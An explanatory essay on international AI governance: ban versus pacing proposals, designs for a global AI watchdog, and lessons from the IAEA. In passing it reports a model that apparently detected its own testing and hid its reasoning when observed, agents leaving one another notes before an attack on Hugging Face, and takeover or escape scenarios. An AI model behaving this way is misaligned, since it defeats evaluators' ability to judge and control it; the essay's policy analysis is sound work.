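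Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the treaty should allow for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if the problem proved easier. They say a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their strongest point is that extinction is permanent, whereas governments can lift a ban that has lasted too long. People who die during an unnecessary extension cannot be brought back either, but that loss is much smaller than extinction.

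Under MIRI's draft, either country with a veto could make the ban permanent. Negotiators might add an expiry date that the council could extend only by agreement, but then either country could end the ban by refusing to extend it, even if no one had solved alignment.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Many critics of a ban would rather slow development down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He thought that gaining even one or two years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

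He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

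On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams (2026) gives their content:

1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor.
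5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance further.

He would let American states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and during that time it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

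At today's speeds, even a 90-day wait would not slow progress much. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build its next model without AI and six months with it. If no AI helped during a 90-day wait, the company would do a quarter of the work in those three months and the rest in four and a half, taking seven and a half months instead of six. A 14-day wait would add about a week. The real delays would be shorter because older models could keep helping. The rule would matter more if self-improvement became very fast, because it would stop each new model from starting on its successor the day it was finished.

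In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's point about authoritarian states is an argument against a pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a treaty that binds every country. The benefits of AI count against any delay, including the one he proposes. His case against a joint halt therefore rests mainly on the claim that developers can build AI safely. thezvi finds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The full pause at the top of his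 September scheme suggests that he might accept one in some circumstances, though he doesn't seem to want one in the November essay.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, also has a commercial interest in continuing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but points out that the only federal bill the company has supported contained none of them. That is a reason to doubt Anthropic's lobbying, though it doesn't make the five principles wrong.

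### OpenAI's limit without a number

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI wants limits that are relative to human abilities, so they could rise as people became more capable.

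Before crossing each capability threshold, developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The company would define the thresholds partly by perplexity. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Altman and Brockman don't specify how far AI should be allowed to exceed people, or who would enforce the limit. They leave the limit itself to "society". In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. A limit close to the human level would ban superintelligence, while a high limit would permit nearly anything a company could build in the next few years. It is also unclear whether AI would be compared with a person working alone or with one who uses AI, in which case every improvement in AI would raise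 the limit.

### Whether slower is enough

Ban advocates object that a slower race still ends in superintelligence. Sanders says a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and would let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would carry on as before with official approval.

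Sanders's comparison, like Miotti's objection to pacing, leaves out safety research. How much a delay helps depends on how fast that research reduces the risk. If the risk is now 10% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, Amodei's two extra years would lower it to 8.1%, or to 2.5% if research halves it each year. Amodei's claim that two years could greatly reduce the risk holds only if research proceeds at something like the faster rate, and he offers no measurement of the actual rate.

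Tests would also have to reveal when a model was unsafe. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under Amodei's second principle, a government could have blocked the release. Pacing would work only if the government blocked releases for as long as the evidence was unclear.

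Every serious competitor would also need to accept the same limits. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Governments would also need a way to measure the pace of AI self-improvement. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei accepts that companies might find ways around limits on the inputs to AI development.

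## What a global AI watchdog could be

A limit on the pace of AI development or a ban on superintelligent AI needs someone to check compliance. Most governments that want an international body for AI have committed to neither policy, and the body they describe could do anything from writing reports to running its own laboratory.

The word "watchdog" covers at least seven functions. The table lists them roughly in order of how much power a state would have to hand over.

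| Function | Usual model | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Very little, beyond some freedom to dispute the facts |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Some freedom to write its own safety rules |
| Keeping an incident register | The IAEA's reporting systems | Secrecy about accidents |
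| Certifying national regulators | ICAO's audits of aviation authorities | The last word on whether its regulator is good enough |
| Inspecting | The IAEA | Control over who enters its data centres and what they learn there |
| Licensing training | No working model; the Baruch Plan of 1946 comes closest | The decision on which models its companies may build |
| Running a joint laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Money and, if the laboratory has a monopoly, its own frontier projects |

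### How the models work

The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, relies on volunteer scientists to review published studies and does no research of its own. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. Governments find it hard to disown findings they have approved, but a full assessment takes five to seven years, which is longer than the time since GPT-4 came out.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets detailed standards for things such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. A government can depart from a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and other countries may refuse to recognise its licences and certificates if they fall below the minimum. Governments mostly comply because their airlines want to fly abroad.

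The IAEA's register of accidents dates from the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, which the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge for more than two days. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to notify the IAEA and affected neighbours of any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The agency also collects reports of minor faults at reactors so that other operators can avoid them. An AI register would need both kinds of report. If rival companies had known about the notes OpenAI's agents left one another before the Hugging Face attack, they could have checked their own systems. But somebody could use a detailed report to repeat the attack, so the register would have to keep some entries confidential, at least until developers had fixed the flaw.

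In countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material each state has declared with what they find. If a state breaks its promises, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement and gave the United States and China the same terms as the nuclear powers, inspectors would have the least access in the two countries where most frontier AI development happens.

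Licensing goes further than inspection, because nobody could start a large training run without the agency's permission. The IAEA has no such power over reactors, which national regulators license. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and the authority was never created. The nearest working example is the European Commission, which licenses many new medicines for the whole European Union on the advice of a common agency. But the EU's members share a court and a parliament, and no global body has either. The technical body in MIRI's draft treaty would have to approve medium-sized training runs, so it would be a licensing agency as well as an inspectorate.

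"A CERN for AI" can mean either a shared international laboratory or a single project that replaces the national ones. CERN opened near Geneva in 1954 so that European countries could share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, each has one vote on the council, and the laboratory publishes its results. A similar AI laboratory would add one more developer to the race, perhaps a more careful one. A single project would require every government to close its own, and CERN is a poor model for that because it has no monopoly on particle accelerators. A laboratory that worked on dangerous AI also could not publish everything it learned.

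Negotiators can combine these functions, but some depend on others. An inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and a licensing agency needs inspectors to find anyone training AI without a licence. A scientific panel or an incident register can start without the others, which is one reason international bodies for AI have begun with reports.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an agency that would rarely need to deal with an AI company at all. Their paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describes an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions. It would work in four steps:

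1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government regulates civilian AI.
2. Each government passes its own laws to meet those standards and runs its own regulator, which deals with the companies.
3. The organisation audits the government and certifies its jurisdiction if the laws and the regulator are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

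Trager and colleagues took the idea from bodies that already assess governments, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. This would intrude less on a state than an IAEA for AI would, since foreign officials would examine its laws and its regulator's work but would not need to be stationed in its laboratories.

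Suppose a country called Norland has several large data centres and sells $5 billion worth of AI products abroad each year, including $4 billion worth to members of the organisation. Auditors find that Norland's law meets the standards, but its regulator has eight employees, has never delayed a release, and may test a model only if the developer agrees. The organisation therefore refuses certification.

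Norland's developers lose their customers in member countries, even if they had always tested their models carefully. A Norland carmaker also loses sales there if a local company trained its driving software. New chips stop arriving, so Norland's data centres fall behind. If a proper regulator would cost $100 million a year, Norland's government has a strong reason to pay for one, and its companies will probably press it to.

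If members buy only $50 million worth of Norland's AI, however, Norland loses less in sales than the regulator costs, and lax rules might even attract developers who want to avoid stricter ones. Only the refusal to sell chips still hurts Norland, and its effect depends on whether the countries in the chip supply chain have joined. Taiwan, one of the most important of these, is not a member of the UN, but an agency that certifies "jurisdictions" might be able to include it more easily than an ordinary UN body could.

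Something like this already happens in aviation. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO's standards and lowered the country's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty fell on the airlines, although the FAA had assessed only the regulator. The United States, a single large market, imposed it without a vote at ICAO.

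AI is harder to trace than an aeroplane. A customs officer cannot see where a car's software was trained, so importers would need documents tracing each AI component to its source. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so Norland's army could train a model that a certified regulator would forbid a company to train.

Other proposals use parts of the design. Fortune (2024) reported that a group of scientists wanted governments to set up national AI authorities and, in the long term, an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of safety measures. These measures would include registering models and setting tripwires, warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would use market access to put pressure on companies directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes their commentary, which suggests that countries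 such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. An American developer could then meet the conditions without waiting for the US government to act, which it could not do under certification.

### OpenAI's inspector

The most powerful watchdog that a leading AI company has proposed is still the one in OpenAI's 2023 post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect and audit these projects and test whether developers met safety standards, and it could set the level of security they needed. It could also restrict deployment, which comes close to licensing, although a developer could apparently finish training a model before the watchdog limited its use.

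Altman and his colleagues expected such an agency to come about in stages. Companies would first adopt some of its future requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. Developers of systems below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on risks to humanity's existence and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They also mentioned a joint project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts could join. This is close to the CERN model.

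Few governments took up the idea of an inspector at the time. More than twenty leaders did so in 2026, but in much more cautious language.

### The Norwegian-Finnish Call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal during the UN General Assembly's high-level week (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on companies to have their models tested before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to the expertise needed to judge AI systems. It also calls on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

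That institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compares it to the IAEA, according to Anews, but the text does not guarantee an equivalent body. The institution could enable verification by developing methods and equipment while states did the checking, or it could employ its own inspectors. The convening role, which is not among the seven functions above, would give governments a fixed reason to meet but would not oblige them to act. Nobody has yet defined the thresholds. The Call is also not binding and creates neither an agency nor a mandatory testing system, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

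Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave the number of countries as 21 a day later. More leaders have since joined, bringing the total above 30 by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's summary of LaForge and Orr. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Several signatories still matter to the AI industry, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and the United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in data centres.

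The text of the Call does not include a request for a slowdown. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the signatories reject one, which overstates the position of at least one of the two organisers. In the Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre says that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. A government could sign the Call whether it favoured a ban, pacing or neither, which probably helped the organisers collect signatures quickly. It also means that the signatories have not agreed on what their institution should do if a model crosses a threshold.

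### Containment, incidents and a deadline

Three weeks later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request in an open letter about AI systems that are good at breaking into computers. The scientists want an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want developers to initially keep frontier models cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. The letter is described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

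On the table's scale, this proposal combines standard-setting with a register. It addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in July more closely than the other proposals do. The scientists want organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a more formal regime. A few days before the letter, however, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to handle rogue AI, although the Commission's president had signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call.

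France, which was missing from that Call at its launch, organised its own in November. At a remote meeting on the 9th, participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers took part, and Stubb gave Finland's support. Seven companies also joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

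The Paris Call, unlike the Norwegian-Finnish text, has companies among its signatories, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A shared evaluation framework can accommodate those differences. Certification could allow only limited variation, because members have to agree on what counts as a pass.

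UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to take no more than a year to develop the framework he called for in Barbados in November, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The "international oversight" he wants could mean any function in the table, from an incident register to licensing. A year is enough for governments to agree on a reporting system, but very little time for a treaty on inspecting data centres. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch expects a global agreement to take years, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit at which Britain hopes to conclude its Manchester compact.

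Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Because these constraints apply to the process, an auditor can check whether a company isolated its tests or reported an incident without having to decide whether a model is superintelligent. Martin and Kelly's proposal falls near the middle of the scale between keeping a register and full inspection. Even if such checks are possible, the United States or China might not admit an auditor.

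### The bodies that already exist

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess research and publish reports to inform policy, without prescribing it. They have no right to enter a company or demand its data.

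The panel works faster than the IPCC. It released a preliminary report in July, within five months of its members' appointment, and its first thematic brief in September. According to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Guterres then invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier AI companies and national safety institutes. The panel needs their help because much of the best evidence about frontier models is never published in journals.

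The preliminary report came out at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, researchers and campaigners to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum whose conclusions are not binding. Guterres announced a child safety pledge there, along with a global fund for AI, a network to help countries build AI skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these would involve inspecting frontier developers. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits both the panel and the Dialogue to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory body that Guterres had appointed. That body did not recommend an inspectorate in 2024, but it wrote that states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

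National safety institutes have the testing skills that the UN lacks. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The institutes compare methods and have tested models together, including agents. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no treaty basis and no power over companies. Britain's institute, for instance, has tested frontier models before release because their developers agreed.

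Bilateral agreements also expand cooperation between institutes. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This could include sharing testing methods and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The statement is non-binding and also covers defence and computing infrastructure.

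China was not among the network's founders. In July 2025, at an annual AI conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization and offered the city as its provisional headquarters. Chinese officials said it would help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, and would spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The body they described would have no inspectors and no power to license anyone. Many governments that own few advanced chips may find it more useful than a watchdog, since their main complaint is that they lack access to AI.

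The Norwegian-Finnish Call favors building on existing mechanisms, and these bodies could perform much of the role of the institution it proposes. The scientific panel could advise on the capability thresholds, the safety institutes could test whether a model had crossed one, and the Dialogue could give states a place to meet. The main difficulty is membership. The United States opposed the panel's appointment, China was not a founding member of the testing network, and most UN member states have no safety institute.

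## The case for and against a global watchdog

The UN's scientific panel and the network of testing institutes already do some of a watchdog's work. Supporters of a stronger body say it could ease four problems: AI can cause harm across borders, rivals do not believe each other's promises, developers can exploit the differences between lax and strict countries, and most states have no say in any of this. Critics answer that existing law can handle much of this. They also expect a central body to leak secrets or serve the wrong interests, to move too slowly for AI, and to have no power over the states that matter most.

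### Harm across borders and the reach of EU law

Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI is a threat "that does not respect the borders we defend", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An agent that escapes from a test in California could attack a hospital in Nairobi within seconds, and Kenya has no right to inspect the test or to know about it.

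The European Union has so far relied on its own law. EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* (2026) observes that Europe makes almost no frontier models but uses binding rules as leverage over those who do. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She says foreign companies take EU rules into account, so Europe helps set the standard elsewhere (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She also thinks the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU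 tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would also start with national laws that don't need an international agency. After the September debates at the UN, he asked every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

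Market access gives a government power over a company only when the company wants to sell something there. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer could build a far more dangerous system outside Europe and use it only for its own research. The October claim by Virkkunen, the EU's most prominent defender of regional law, that the AI Act was sufficient to handle rogue AI is therefore most plausible for products sold in Europe. A few weeks earlier she had said that the Act's duties do not apply globally and that the world really needs common norms, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. She does not want a ban or a slowdown, which she considers unrealistic because somebody will always be willing to go faster (ABC Color's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global*,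 2026).

### Checking a rival without trusting it

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, neither would take the other's word that it was complying. Each could use its own spies and satellites, but third countries would have little reason to believe what either reported. A neutral inspectorate could give everyone the same evidence. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, while the United States insisted that there was one. The agency was right, but its report did not stop the United States from invading.

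In a more encouraging case, South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and then invited the IAEA to confirm that they were gone. Few people would have believed its word alone. When a government has stopped a dangerous project, a neutral inspector can convince others of this better than the government can.

The objection to a global watchdog is that its inspectors would learn secrets they could leak. A nuclear inspector can weigh a drum of uranium without being able to take it, but an inspector with full access to an AI developer's systems could copy the model. Even a short description of a new training method might be worth billions to a competitor. Inspectors' home governments may also pressure them. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the money could tempt IAEA staff to spy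 for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

A watchdog can reduce this risk by asking for less access. Its inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, and they can test a model by sending it questions without receiving its weights. But inspectors with less access also miss more, so a country with something to hide could use commercial secrecy as an excuse to limit what they see.

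### Common rules and who writes them

Virkkunen thinks competition between AI companies is now so intense that some may release products they have not tested enough. Governments compete too. A frontier developer cannot easily move, since its data centres take years to build and need as much power as a city, but it can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, has said that Washington will not let others regulate US companies so heavily that they cannot overtake China. A common minimum standard would make it easier for a government to be strict, because its rivals would have to meet that standard too.

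That works only if the minimum is good. If AI companies or a great power controlled the body that set it, lax rules would spread everywhere with official approval. An honest mistake would spread the same way, whereas separate regulators at least make different mistakes.

Critics saw the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 as an example of undue influence. France chaired it, and four people briefed the council. Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The briefers at a similar debate a year earlier were António Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

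Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with shared tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He called the unequal distribution of powerful AI a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and warned against "fear-based narratives" (FinanzNachrichten's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio called for licensing frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

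A former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, complained in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only voice from outside the industry. Apart from the diplomats, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the Global South. The council could have invited Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. The briefing also did not cover the economic and social effects of AI.

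The complaint is fair, since three of the four briefers came from companies that a watchdog might one day inspect. But those companies asked for more than the American government would accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The companies asked for tests and incident reports, which leave a developer free to decide what to build. In press accounts of the meeting, only Bengio called for licences, although Amodei accepted two months later that the US government should be able to block unsafe models.

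In an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 experts set out conditions that would make capture by companies harder. They say outside evaluators must have as much access as senior employees, keep full control of what they publish, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and be protected from retaliation (described in Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says*, 2026). An international agency could write the same conditions into its statute.

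It is harder for a watchdog to stay independent of great powers, because they fund it and help choose its leaders. In 2026, Grossi campaigned to become UN Secretary-General while his agency was reporting on a country at war with a permanent member of the Security Council. Any permanent member can veto a candidate for that post. Nothing suggests that his candidacy changed his findings, but a founding treaty could still bar the head of an AI agency from seeking such a post while in office.

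### A say for the other 191

Britain and the United States get some assurance from voluntary tests of frontier models. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same. To show what they lack, he cites the US government's use of export controls in mid-2026 to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everybody. Two weeks later, the government let about a hundred American institutions use it again. European officials were frustrated, but the White House had made both decisions without them.

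Accascina wants a UN body whose technical staff could work inside the laboratories. He expects companies to find this useful because they already volunteer for tests, partly for the credential.

The strongest states might ignore a global watchdog. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. According to an article in IPS Journal, Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he returned to office, and the effort fell apart. A small country's vote in an AI agency would be worth little if the agency had no access to American or Chinese developers, but it would still have some value if the agency published test methods or warnings that the country could use at home and could not afford to produce itself.

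### What an IAEA for AI could copy

Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, both want an AI watchdog similar to the IAEA, though the comparison is only partly valid.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Yes |
| Sites to inspect | Reactors and enrichment plants | Large data centres | Yes, for large training runs |
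| Bargain | Help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections | Access to chips or models in return for restraint | It could, but nobody has agreed the terms |
| Copying | Material can be in only one place | A model can be in thousands | No |
| Civilian use | Power stations need much weaker uranium than bombs do | The same model serves a hospital and a hacker | No |
| Leading developers | States, or companies under close state control | Private companies | Only partly |
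| Measure of danger | Kilograms and level of enrichment | None that everyone accepts | No |

The difference over copying affects the IAEA's most basic method, which is bookkeeping. Inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 107 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 3 kg is a measurement error or whether somebody took it. The same accounting works for chips, since a chip that someone moves to a hidden data centre is missing from the old one. It does not work for models, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

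The IAEA also has a figure for how much material is roughly enough for a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment, and a bomb needs about 90%, so there was a wide gap between uranium Iran could justify as civilian and uranium it could use in a weapon. An AI inspector has no such figure. Training compute and perplexity are proxies, and neither measures how close a developer is to a catastrophe.

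Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to a global watchdog than it looks. The IAEA deals with governments, which must make their companies cooperate, and the US government has shown that it can take a model offline. It is unclear whether it would do so for an international agency.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. He told the Russian news site Lenta in October that advanced work may be secret, that AI has a vast number of users, and that it spreads quickly and gets built into many other systems. He called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible. His point about secrecy applies both to an agency that tried to supervise all AI and to one that covered only the training of frontier models. His points about users and spread are strong objections to the first but much weaker ones to the second,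 because few companies train frontier models and the training needs very large data centres.

### What the IAEA's record shows

For twenty years the IAEA mostly checked the material that states declared, at the sites they declared. Iraq exploited this by building a weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, partly in other buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, when Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 gave them much wider access (Mayhew, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* describes Iraq as compliant with its safeguards agreement before the war. PNNL, an American government laboratory, calls the programme a violation, which is more accurate because the agreement required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material. Inspections failed to detect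 this violation, and an AI agency that visited only declared data centres could fail in the same way.

Inspectors in North Korea detected a problem within months, but other governments found no lasting solution to it. North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. Inspectors took samples, and their analysis did not match the amount of plutonium that North Korea said it had separated from its nuclear waste. The IAEA suspected undeclared plutonium and asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. When North Korea refused, the agency called for a special inspection, its strongest tool (Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*). North Korea refused that too, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments negotiated and the crisis eased for some years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors found the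 discrepancy.

Both cases led the agency to widen its powers through Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was meant to take two years. The IAEA's board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, according to Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. States that accept it give inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places, so the agency can judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The protocol is voluntary. By November 2022, 134 states without nuclear weapons had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Iran applied it from January 2016 until February 2021.

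This does improve detection, but the agency took six years after the discovery in Iraq to adopt the new rules. Six years ago the best language model was GPT-3. An AI watchdog that took as long to close a loophole would be writing rules for obsolete systems, so its staff would need the power to change technical rules without a new treaty.

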